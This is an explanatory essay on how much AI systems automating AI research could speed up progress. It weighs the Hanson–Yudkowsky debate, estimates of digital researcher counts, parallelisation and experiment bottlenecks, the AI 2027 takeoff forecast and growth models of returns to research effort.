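The economist Robin Hanson doubts that a single AI project could leave the rest of the world behind, and he debated this with Yudkowsky on a blog in late 2008. Hanson began by imagining a company called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that all help improve one another and plans to keep improving them until it takes over much of the economy. He asked whether a sensible investor would believe this plan. The closest real example he offered was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who wanted to use computer tools to build better ones. Engelbart's work was very influential, but his laboratory didn't take over any part of the economy.

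Hanson argues that most progress comes from many small innovations across the whole economy, and little from big insights. Firms copy, buy and adapt one another's ideas, so even a brilliant team produces only a small part of the progress it depends on.

Yudkowsky replies that civilisation puts less thought into any one problem than you would expect from the number of people in it. Most people aren't scientists, most scientists work on something else, and every scientist has to spend years learning what others already know. He suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy enough computing power to match the effective effort humanity puts into AI research.

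Hanson has been closer to right on this point so far. The leading AI systems have come from large companies with huge computing budgets, not from one small team with a brilliant design. But his objection is mainly about who would pull ahead, and much less about how fast things would go. Although he is the sceptic in this debate, he also expected a great acceleration, but one that everyone shared in. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson predicted machine intelligence would make the world economy double in between a month and a year, compared with about 23 years at 3 per cent growth.

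### What evolution suggests

Yudkowsky's other evidence comes from human evolution. Human brains look much like scaled-up chimpanzee brains, around four times the size by his figure, yet only humans have been to the Moon. If a fairly modest change in the brain made that much difference, a modest improvement on the human mind might make a similar difference.

Yudkowsky also argues that intelligence didn't become steeply harder for evolution to improve. In a population of half a million, a mutation that gives its carriers a 3 per cent advantage has about a 6 per cent chance of spreading to everyone, which takes about 875 generations. With a hundredth of that advantage, it has a hundredth of the chance and takes a hundred times as long. If each improvement to the brain had brought much less benefit than the one before, human intelligence would have almost stopped evolving. He concedes that if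 people preferred the cleverest available mates, a tiny gain in intelligence could have brought a large reproductive advantage, which would make the returns to intelligence look better than they were.

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* gives two reasons to doubt the analogy. Evolution selected for survival and reproduction, and humans may not have been so far ahead of earlier hominids by that standard. Human talent for physics was a by-product of that selection, whereas AI companies try to build useful abilities directly, so they would probably build something slightly worse than a human physicist before they built something better. Humans may also owe their success less to individual intelligence than to language, which lets them pass on what they learn.

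The language explanation seems particularly damaging. People had modern brains for tens of thousands of years before anyone did modern science, so much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees must come from accumulated knowledge. AI systems already get a large share of that knowledge from their training data, so passing human level wouldn't necessarily bring a second gain of the same kind.

AI Impacts was mainly asking whether AI progress would make a sudden jump, and a feedback loop could speed up progress smoothly, without one. It considers the loop separately and finds the case for an explosion unconvincing, because positive feedback is common but very rarely comes to dominate the world. It still regards the question as open, and would change its mind if, for example, a quantitative model based on how the parts of the loop actually affect one another implied very fast growth.

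Good, Yudkowsky and others argue convincingly that better AI would help produce still better AI, and most of their critics can accept that much. But we can't work out from Turing or chimpanzees how much extra research each improvement would bring, or how much more research the next one would need. Economists and AI researchers have to estimate both from data.

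## How much would human-level AI speed up AI research?

Suppose a company has just trained a system that does AI research as well as its own skilled staff, and it runs as many copies as its chips allow. The speedup from these copies, before any of them has built a better successor, is easier to estimate than any later speedup. Even so, it is much harder to estimate how much the copies would speed up research than how many of them the company could run.

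### How many researchers could one company run?

Chan and colleagues estimate the size of this workforce with a single division. OpenAI alone has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion (10^13) tokens a day. To find how many tokens go into a day of research, they use a set of AI research tasks on which models generated about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. So:

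10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5) tokens per researcher-day = 2 × 10^7 researchers

That is 20 million researchers at one company, while the leading AI companies now employ thousands. The number of tokens in a researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million researchers.

The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI produces about 19 trillion tokens a day and compared this with a human working day in two ways. The first uses the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute or some 240,000 tokens in eight hours, which would make OpenAI's output equal to that of 80 million workers. But a token of human thought may not be worth the same as a token from a model, so the second uses the number of tokens a model needs to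 do a person's work. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, which implies 2.4 million to 24 million workers. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median of 7 million, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older approach, which divides a company's computing power by that of a human brain, gives only about 100,000.

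Chan and colleagues assume that expert-level systems will need no more compute to run than today's. This could easily be wrong at first. If the first such system needed a hundred times as much compute for each day's work, 20 million researchers would become 200,000. The estimate also assumes that OpenAI would use all its inference compute for research. If it kept nine-tenths for customers, it would have a tenth as many researchers. With both corrections, it would still have 20,000, more than any AI company employs today.

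### Why 5,000 times the researchers wouldn't mean 5,000 times the pace

If the company has 4,000 human researchers and engineers, 20 million copies would multiply its research staff by 5,000, but it would not get 5,000 times as much research done. The economist Phil Trammell explains why in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) by comparing research with manufacturing. If you double everything that goes into making a product, you can make at least twice as many, but twice as many researchers may make the same discovery twice, and the repeat is worth almost nothing.

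Economists represent this with the parallel penalty, λ. If a company multiplies its research labour by *N*, the pace of research rises by a factor of *N*^λ. Tadepalli calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, because a value below 1 means that researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.5, a company has to quadruple its staff to double its pace. The table applies the formula to several increases in labour, as illustrations rather than forecasts.

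| Increase in research labour | Pace if λ = 0.3 | Pace if λ = 0.5 | Pace if λ = 0.7 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 times | 2 times | 3 times | 5 times |
| 1,000 times | 8 times | 32 times | 126 times |
| 5,000 times | 13 times | 71 times | 388 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 63 times | 1,000 times | about 16,000 times |

The penalty also makes the number of copies less important. The top of Chan and colleagues' range is a hundred times the bottom, but at λ = 0.3 this changes the pace by only a factor of four. The pace depends more on whether λ is 0.3 or 0.5 than on whether the company has 20 million or 50 million researchers.

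Nobody knows λ very well. Chan and colleagues use an average value of 1.40, from a study of three subfields of AI research. Taken literally, this would mean that researchers help one another so much that 1,000 times the labour makes research about 16,000 times as fast. They use the value only to compare with idea difficulty, β, when they work out whether progress would keep accelerating, and they warn that such models may fail for extremely large amounts of labour. The estimate may also be too high. Computing power grew along with the number of researchers in the period studied, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from chips. Tadepalli points out that historical data can't identify λ separately from the other parameters in his model, only in combination with them.

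Values between 0.3 and 0.5 are therefore closer to informed guesses than to measurements. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) in effect uses 0.7 when a company grows from 800 to 4,000 staff and 0.3 from 4,000 to 200,000. This seems sensible, since a larger staff probably duplicates more of its work.

### Work that has to happen in order

Trammell thinks even this formula overstates the speedup, because it sets no limit on how fast research can go. At λ = 0.3, it implies that a company could make research 1,000 times faster by hiring ten billion times as many researchers, and could reach any speed by hiring enough of them.

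He gives the example of engineers trying to make a factory produce robots more cheaply or quickly. No number of today's engineers could double the factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it, and will probably need several rounds of this. An accurate simulator of the production line would let them test many changes at once, so the limit on their speed depends on their tools and could rise as the tools improve.

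Trammell calls tools of this kind "parallelization technology". In his model, the effective amount of research labour is the smaller of the number of researchers a company has and the number its tools can keep usefully busy. If the tools can keep 100,000 busy, the other 19.9 million copies add nothing. The company then effectively has 25 times its original staff, and at λ = 0.5 its research goes 5 times faster instead of 71 times.

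Trammell expects two things to limit how much AI research can speed up. The first is that training runs and experiments contain long chains of calculations, each of which has to wait for the one before. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but it needs faster chips or other technical advances to get through each chain sooner. The second is that researchers have to coordinate. A million of them are useful only if they can come up with different plans, learn from one another's results and fit the pieces together. They can't avoid this by testing every possible model, because a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) possible versions even if each parameter were a single bit.

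Trammell accepts that switching from human to machine researchers could raise this limit a great deal at once, because copies can share what they know so easily. If it did, the limit might not slow a company much until the number of copies had grown further. But the similarity of the copies lowers it. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

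Trammell says researchers have barely studied where the ceiling lies. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time. At some size, extra agents would mostly repeat work others had already done. The experiment would need to separate this effect from the problem getting harder as the easy improvements run out.

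### Thinking faster and waiting for experiments

A company can avoid some of the crowding by running fewer copies at a higher speed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, suggests in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a company could speed up its AI researchers from about five times human speed to about a hundred times by running only a million of them.

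Making researchers faster speeds up research more than adding researchers does, because a researcher who works twice as fast doesn't duplicate anyone else's work. In the earlier example, 20 million researchers made research 13 times faster at λ = 0.3. Running a million copies at 20 times human speed instead would give the company the same number of researcher-days, but would make research about 105 times faster (20 × 250^0.3) if research consisted entirely of thinking.

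Researchers also have to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose a project takes 100 days, of which people spend 80 thinking and 20 waiting. If AI does the thinking 50 times faster, the 80 days shrink to 1.6, but the 20 days of waiting stay the same. The project now takes 21.6 days, so the speed-up is:

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 50) ≈ 4.6

Even infinitely fast thinking would leave 20 days of waiting, so the project could never go more than five times faster. Raising the speed of thought from 50 to 500 times human speed would make the project only 7 per cent faster. The 80/20 split is made up for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. Thinking 50 times faster would speed up the project more than 14-fold if waiting took up 5 per cent of it, but less than twofold if waiting took up half.

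This is a simple case of a more general model by the economist Benjamin Jones. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), he shows that the effect of AI on any field of research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A company that looks only at how fast its AI researchers think therefore misses most of what determines the result.

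Better planning can reduce the waiting, however. A researcher who thinks 50 times faster can put the equivalent of months of human effort into choosing the right experiment and checking the code before running it. If this cut the waiting from 20 days to 5, the whole project would take 6.6 days and go 15 times faster. Much of the disagreement about the size of the first speed-up is about how much waiting better planning can remove.

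### A decade of progress in a year

In the best-known claim about this speed-up, Aschenbrenner argues that automated researchers could probably compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. He estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold each year, so a decade of progress would be a 100,000-fold improvement. He compares this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

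His estimate of perhaps 100 million human-equivalent researchers is near the top of Chan and colleagues' range. The main difference is probably his lower estimate of how much a person thinks. He assumes 100 tokens a minute, or 48,000 in an eight-hour day, which is about a tenth of Chan and colleagues' central figure.

The claim requires only a tenfold speed-up, which Aschenbrenner gets from a million-fold increase in research effort and calls conservative. In the formula above, a tenfold gain from a million times the labour means a λ of about 1/6, well below 0.3. He has already allowed for more duplication than most people assume, so it is a weak objection that researchers duplicate each other's work.

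Waiting is a much bigger problem for him. A tenfold speed-up is impossible if unavoidable waiting takes up more than a tenth of current project time. To achieve that speed-up in the 80/20 project, AI researchers who think 50 times faster would have to cut the waiting from 20 days to about 8.

Aschenbrenner thinks they could. He considers limited compute for experiments the most important bottleneck and says it rules out an overnight explosion. But he argues that AI researchers would get at least ten times as much out of the same compute. People he asked at AI companies agreed that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments should cut the compute needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten. An intern told him about suggesting many experiments to a senior researcher, who kept saying there was no need to run them because the result was already predictable. An AI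 system trained to predict the results of millions of experiments might be even better at such predictions. He suggests that a company could do just one or two big training runs during the year, or give up some of its efficiency gains to finish one in days.

These are good reasons to expect less waiting, but they are mostly insiders' impressions, and we can't tell from them whether the waiting would fall by half or by nine-tenths.

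Aschenbrenner also reports an objection from his friend James Bradbury, who questions how valuable extra researchers would be. At least tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, yet perhaps a thousand people inside the leading companies produce most of the progress in frontier algorithms. Bradbury thinks the academics don't contribute more because they don't have enough compute. Aschenbrenner replies that far fewer academics are of comparable quality, that most of them have worked on other things, and that they can't see what companies have learned about training large models.

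The last reply seems to me the strongest defence of his claim, because AI researchers inside a company would have that knowledge. But millions of them would have to share the chips that a thousand people use now, leaving each with far less compute than a typical academic has, so Bradbury's objection still holds at least in part.

### What if researchers were ten times slower?

Chan and colleagues offer a thought experiment for people who doubt that more research labour would help much if compute stayed the same. If there were a tenth as many human researchers today, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed, AI progress would probably slow dramatically. It would be a strange coincidence if today's amount of research labour were exactly the point beyond which more stops helping.

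Greenblatt and Lifland illustrate this intuition by comparing three imaginary companies. Each has a total of 10 million H100-years of compute (an H100 is an Nvidia AI chip).

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a frontier AI company | Similar to frontier companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |

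AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent a single calendar year in which AI researchers work 50 times faster than people. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most about a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's achievements. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so they expect at least a tenfold speed-up, and their best guess is around 20 times. Anyone who thinks SlowCorp would be far slower than NormalCorp, but AutomatedCorp hardly faster, has to explain why the two steps would have such different effects.

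The 80/20 project provides one explanation. If people thought 50 times more slowly, the 100-day project would take 4,020 days, or about 40 times as long, because thinking would take up nearly all of the time. If they thought 50 times faster, the project would go only 4.6 times faster, because the experiments would still take 20 days. Greenblatt and Lifland consider a similar case, in which a farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the wheat crop, while one with a hundred times more gains very little.

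They doubt that this makes a big difference in AI research. Research compute has grown more than ten-million-fold since about 2012, so progress is unlikely to depend on a narrow balance between compute and labour. They also imagine aliens who have our chips but think 50 times more slowly. Thinking at our speed would look to these aliens much as AutomatedCorp looks to us, and the aliens could make all the same arguments for why it wouldn't help.

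But the aliens could check how much thinking faster would help by measuring how they spend their time. On the 80/20 project, they would spend 99.5 per cent of it thinking, so they could infer that faster thinking would speed up the project almost in proportion. An AI company can do the same by recording how long its researchers spend waiting for results. This record wouldn't be conclusive, because slower researchers might choose larger experiments that take longer to run, but it would be better evidence than the symmetry argument.

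The reverse intuition is a convincing argument that millions of good researchers would make more than a negligible difference. It gives much less support to a speedup of around 20 times, which requires waiting to take up less than 5 per cent of current project time.

### One jump or several?

All of these estimates compare research done by people alone with research done by AI, but no company will switch from one to the other all at once. Planned Obsolescence's *AIs accelerating AI research*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, describes researchers giving each new model whatever work it can do, so that progress speeds up well before AI can do all of the research.

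Aschenbrenner expects something similar. In his timeline, AI engineers with some blind spots first make research 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Systems that can do more than 90 per cent of the work then raise the speedup to three times or more, and full automation raises it to ten. On those figures, automating the last human task at a company would make its research about three times as fast as it was just before.

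## How would a superintelligence's research speed-up compare?

Faster thinking is the most obvious advantage of a superintelligence, but it would speed up research that depends on experiments surprisingly little. In the 100-day project from the last section, people spend 80 days thinking and 20 waiting for experiments. Human-level AI that thinks 50 times faster than people would finish the project 4.6 times faster. A superintelligence that thinks 1,000 times faster than people would finish the thinking in about two hours but still wait 20 days for experiments, so it would finish the project only about 5 times faster.

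Now suppose it also needs only a tenth of the experiments, because it picks better ones and learns more from each. The waiting falls to 2 days, and the speed-up is:

1 ÷ (0.02 + 0.8 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 48

| AI system | Thinking | Waiting | Speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human-level: thinks 50 times faster | 1.6 days | 20 days | 4.6 times |
| Thinks 1,000 times faster | 0.08 days | 20 days | 5 times |
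| Thinks 50 times faster, needs a tenth of the experiments | 1.6 days | 2 days | 28 times |
| Superintelligent: thinks 1,000 times faster, needs a tenth of the experiments | 0.08 days | 2 days | 48 times |

On these figures, a superintelligence would speed up the project about ten times as much as a human-level system, mostly through better judgement. Better judgement alone raises the speed-up from 4.6 to 28, whereas extra speed alone raises it to 5. Extra speed becomes useful again only once the waiting time has shrunk, and extra copies are no better than extra speed if they only shorten the thinking time.

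Like the 80/20 split, the tenfold saving is made up. How much a superintelligence would outdo a human-level system therefore depends heavily on how many experiments it could skip.

### How could it manage with fewer experiments?

AI researchers call the relevant skill *research taste*. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting model, describes it as the ability to set research directions, choose experiments and learn from them. Better taste increases how much researchers learn from each experiment, whereas faster coding lets them start it sooner.

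Cutting the number of experiments tenfold through taste alone would be hard. Suppose one idea in twenty works, so a company that tests ideas at random runs about 20 experiments for each success. To get this down to two, an AI system that keeps nine-tenths of the good ideas would have to reject about 95 per cent of the bad ones before testing them.

A superintelligence could also learn more from small experiments. If tests on tiny models reliably predicted what would work in huge ones, most large tests would be unnecessary. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that more research might improve this. But they warn that small experiments may be a poor guide to what works in the largest models.

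A new paradigm, a fundamentally different way to build AI, might change how much the experiments cost. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, concludes that AI progress averaged over a year could be more than ten times faster than it has been, but won't be 30 times faster without a major paradigm shift. Its model extrapolates existing trends, so it can't be used to estimate how likely a superintelligence would be to find a new paradigm.

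Better coordination would help too. In a human organisation, one team often repeats another's failed experiment because nobody recorded the failure. Copies of an AI that shared everything they learned would run it only once. This would save experiments as well as thought, but only experiments that would otherwise be repeated.

### What can't intelligence remove?

No system can work out what its evidence leaves open. Two theories of how a training method behaves might fit every small experiment equally well but predict different results for a model a thousand times larger. A superintelligence would probably notice the difference sooner than a person would, and might find a way to test the theories with fewer resources, but it would still have to run the test.

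Some processes, such as cell division and metal fatigue, also take a fixed amount of time. In AI research the most important delay is the training run. Chan and colleagues suggest two ways around it: improving the same model repeatedly after its main training, or using more efficient methods to reach a given level of ability with less training. They say it is unclear how far either can go. With the second, a company that uses a tenfold gain in efficiency to finish training ten times sooner can't also use it to train a better model. A superintelligence might also find a way to train with fewer sequential steps, but some steps would still have to follow others.

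In chaotic systems, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, measurements that are 1,000 times more accurate extend a forecast by only about 20 days, because 1,000 is roughly ten doublings. Greater intelligence could produce a better model of the atmosphere, but it couldn't make up for measurements that nobody had taken. This limit matters less when we need only an average. We can predict that next July in London will be warmer than January, even though we can't forecast the weather on a given day that month.

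Other problems require too much computation. Mathematicians have proved that as a chessboard gets larger, the number of steps any program needs to play perfectly eventually grows faster than any fixed power of the board's size. For many other problems, including those that protect encrypted messages, nobody has found a fast method, but one might exist, and a superintelligence might find it.

Computational hardness is probably the least serious of these limits for AI research. Developers only need a better model than the one they have, and existing training methods find good solutions without finding the best possible ones. Training time and the need to test ideas at full size are harder to avoid.

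### What did AI 2027 predict?

The best-known numerical estimates come from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI research accelerates until AI surpasses people at everything. Its appendix, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), estimates the research speed-up at each of four milestones. The estimates count only software progress and assume that training compute doesn't increase.

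| Milestone | What the AI system can do | Research speed-up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman coder | Coding for AI research, as well as the company's best coder | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | All AI research, as well as the best human researcher | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, vastly better than the best human researcher | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every cognitive task, vastly better than the best human | 2,000 times |

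The first three milestones also require the AI to complete its tasks 30 times faster than the best person, with 30 times as many AI agents as the company has researchers. "Vastly better" means that the superintelligent researcher's lead over the best human is twice the best human's lead over the company's median researcher, measured in doublings of the value of their work.

To estimate how much a superhuman coder would speed up research, Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied several guesses. They suggest that if a company today gave its best team all of its compute instead of a fifth, the team might become only 1.5 times faster, because the chips would often sit idle while people wrote code. With almost instant coding, the team might become about five times faster. They guess that being able to concentrate compute in this way would speed up research overall by a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments,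 fewer bugs and more elaborate tests add further gains, while the blind spots that identical copies share slightly reduce the total. The product is 5.8, which they round down to 5.

The same method gives 417 for the superhuman AI researcher. They thought this was too high and relied on two other methods instead.

One estimate starts with researchers who work 30 times faster but share the same chips, so each has a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thought. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate from informal polls that this would cut their progress to 22 per cent of what it would otherwise be, which leaves a speed-up of about 7. They multiply this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best. They then roughly halve the result because the copies lack diversity, which gives a final speed-up of 26.

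The other method uses a survey in which five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. Their answers ranged from 1.5 to 20 times the current pace of AI progress and averaged about 5. Kokotajlo and Lifland double this average to convert it from overall progress to software progress, then multiply by 2.5 to account for the quality of the workers, and get a 24-fold speed-up in software progress.

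They were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely. I think the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both methods use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Also, only the first method lowers its estimate to account for lost diversity. With the same reduction, the second would give about 13.

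The step from human-level to superintelligent research relies on even less evidence. The eight friends' median answer was that a company whose researchers all had the best person's taste would progress 3.25 times as fast as one where everyone had median taste. A superintelligent AI researcher is above the best human by twice the gap between median and best, which multiplies the speed-up by 3.25², or about 10, and raises it from 25 to 250. Artificial superintelligence is a further jump about 1.25 times as large, which would multiply the speed-up by nearly 18. Kokotajlo and Lifland reduce this multiplier to 8 because they expect diminishing returns, giving a final speed-up of 2,000.

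A single survey answer about differences between people determines most of the gap between 25 and 2,000. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that such differences show no sign of levelling off at the top, and that it would be a coincidence if the best living researchers were close to the limit. They think the best possible research taste might be at least 1,000 times as productive as that of the best people today. It is reasonable to expect some room above human level, but each further step might be worth less than the last. Kokotajlo and Lifland call parts of their own reasoning highly speculative, and in December 2025 they added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

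### Criticism and revisions

A common objection is that bottlenecks, such as gathering data from people, would rule out such large speed-ups. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that a slow task limits the speed-up only if the AI does the same project. An AI with superb taste could choose experiments that were each worth ten times as much, and so make ten times the progress even if every experiment took as long as before.

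This is the reasoning behind the 48-fold speed-up above. It's correct but incomplete, because the experiments that remain can still limit how fast research goes. At a speed-up of 2,000, AI would make a year's worth of human progress in under four and a half hours. A training run that now takes three months would have to take about an hour, or the AI would have to make most of its discoveries without finishing one. Better algorithms could shorten the run a great deal, but the forecast gives no reason to think they would shorten it that much.

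Forethought's estimates are lower, although it drew on some of the same surveys. It estimates that replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster would speed up software progress by a factor of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. Most of the gap between 8 and 25 comes from the quality of the researchers. Multiplying 8 by the same 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best gives 20, so the two groups roughly agree about the first speed-up. They differ more about what happens afterwards, and Forethought puts *AI 2027* towards the aggressive end of its own range.

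Forethought also describes what a superintelligent workforce might look like, using an estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A million-fold gain in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) might turn 30,000 expert-level systems thinking at 30 times human speed into 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. Each would exceed the best human by about three times the gap between top and median experts.

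Using the earlier figures, with a parallel penalty of 0.3, a thousand times as many workers make progress about 8 times faster. Thinking four times faster multiplies that by at most 4, for a combined speed-up of at most about 32. Three steps of improvement in taste, each multiplying progress by 3.25, give a slightly larger speed-up of about 34. Waiting for experiments would reduce the value of extra workers and speed much further.

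In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced its original forecast with a model built largely around research taste. The model estimates how quickly AI systems' taste improves, based on how fast they have moved through the human range on other measures. Its median forecast is less aggressive than the original. With the median settings, improvements in taste alone can't keep research accelerating, but they can in 38 per cent of the simulations.

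*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, which the group published in August 2026, added to the model the time it takes to retrain an AI system with new algorithms. Earlier versions had left this out, and including it slowed the forecast somewhat. The update also raised some of the taste estimates because early results from a P-Zero Research test put Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, level with human experts at research taste. The test covered only tasks with answers that researchers could verify.

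In episode *50* of the AXRP podcast (2026), from the same month, Lifland said that the most important parameter is how quickly AI systems gain taste as they become more capable, and that almost nobody has studied it publicly. He accepted some of the blogger titotal's criticisms of the original *AI 2027* timelines model, but did not accept the view that such forecasts have little value.

### Can AI already tell which ideas will work?

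Researchers can test part of research taste by asking a model to predict the results of experiments that people have already run. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave language models descriptions of two competing ideas for the same research goal and asked which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3, did no better than chance, even with a tool that retrieved relevant papers. The researchers concluded that models need to be set up properly for the task, and built their own system, which they also tested on unpublished projects.

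A later paper, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), found that smaller models with special training matched or outperformed leading general-purpose models. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems now predict more accurately than human experts in some situations.

This suggests that taste is at least partly a skill that models can learn from past results. Kokotajlo and Lifland had worried that learning it might be hard because the right answers are so difficult to obtain. The result is much weaker evidence for a tenfold saving in experiments, because choosing the better of two ideas is easier than finding the one in a thousand worth a year of a company's compute. A model trained on published results may also learn what has tended to work so far and do worse on a truly new approach. The 2026 paper covers only research on language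 processing, and its authors say they haven't done enough experiments to show how well their model would help researchers choose ideas in practice.

### Superhuman results in mathematics

Mathematics provides the most impressive evidence of AI going beyond people. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had developed with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed, and was perhaps the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

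Alpöge wrote the 17-million-line proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematical library certified both the statement and the proof as correct, after running several independent checkers. The certificate covers the original Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge also claims to have proved a more general version. In December the Clay Mathematics Institute had not yet decided whether to award him its $1 million prize, and the mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understood the proof.

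If we accept the certificate, AI has contributed most of a result that people had failed to reach for more than 160 years. Dividing those years by the months that Alpöge and Claude spent would be a poor measure of the speed-up, because many leading mathematicians had spent little time on the problem. They saw no promising way to attack it, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains. Alpöge also steered Claude towards the approach that worked, so the proof is not a clean measure of what AI can do alone. And if people would never have found the proof, the speed-up for that problem is infinite, which doesn't help us estimate the average. Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipated this difficulty and said they weren't sure how to handle it.

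Mathematics is also unusually favourable to AI because nobody has to wait for an experiment. If the 100-day project were all thinking, a system that thought 1,000 times faster would finish it 1,000 times sooner, even if its research taste were no better. Checking an argument also takes little effort and gives a nearly certain answer. Claude could try a very large number of arguments and use a computer to discard the bad ones, and other people could confirm the final result in a day without understanding it.

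Some AI research is similar. Mowshowitz describes an OpenAI test in which a model has to write a small program that performs a calculation faster on one of the company's chips while producing the same output. A computer can check each attempt almost immediately, so superhuman results would be unsurprising. But to find out whether a new design makes a better frontier model, a company may have to train a large one for weeks, and the AI can learn much less from the single noisy result than from a proof checker's feedback.

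## Does each gain speed up the next one enough to keep accelerating?

A company that fully automated its AI research might make progress ten times faster for a year and then slow down again. Each improvement to the software would let it run more or better AI researchers on the same chips. But the easiest improvements would come first, so each one would take more work than the last. Progress would keep accelerating only if the research workforce grew faster than the amount of work each improvement needed.

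Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this with a toy example in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). A company's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers contain enough ideas to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need 3 months to write 6 papers, and four researchers need 4.5 months to write 18. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, so the growth rate keeps falling.

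Now suppose the second and third doublings need only 3 papers and 4.5 papers. Research still gets harder, but the doublings take 2 months, then 1.5, then a little over 1. Because each doubling also doubles the workforce, doublings get faster if each needs less than twice as many papers as the last, and slower if each needs more.

### The growth equation

Chan and colleagues describe the same race with an equation that economists use for research in general:

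dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here *A* is the quality of the AI software, dA/dt is how fast it improves, and *E* is the amount of research labour. The exponent λ is the same parallel penalty as before, and β is idea difficulty, which says how much harder further improvements become as the software gets better. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate, which has to rise if progress is to accelerate:

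growth rate of *A* = E^λ ÷ A^β

If β is 1 and labour stays the same, the growth rate halves every time the software doubles in quality. AI companies have avoided this slowdown so far by hiring more people and buying more chips.

After full automation, better software would itself supply the extra labour. If an improvement halves the compute that each AI researcher needs, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Research labour is then proportional to software quality, so we can replace *E* with a constant times *A*:

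growth rate of *A* = c × A^(λ−β)

The letter c is another constant. Researchers usually compare λ and β using a ratio called the returns to research effort, *r* = λ ÷ β. If *r* is above 1, the growth rate rises as the software improves, so progress accelerates. If *r* is below 1, progress slows down. If *r* is exactly 1, software quality keeps doubling at regular intervals.

The weakest step in this derivation is the link between better software and more labour. The link is straightforward when an improvement makes AI researchers cheaper to run, but many improvements make them more capable instead. Chan and colleagues assume that labour grows in proportion to those gains too, an assumption they call potentially questionable. Nobody knows how many of last year's AI researchers it would take to match one of this year's.

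### Is *r* above 1?

One attraction of *r* is that researchers can estimate it before anyone has automated AI research. While software improves at a steady rate, the top and bottom of the fraction E^λ ÷ A^β must be growing equally fast, which implies that:

*r* = growth rate of software quality ÷ growth rate of research labour

Forethought gives a rough estimate of *r* for computer algorithms in general. On large problems, the typical algorithm became about 28 per cent more efficient each year, while US employment and degrees in computing grew by around 7 per cent a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an *r* of about 4, although Eth and Davidson caution against putting much trust in this figure.

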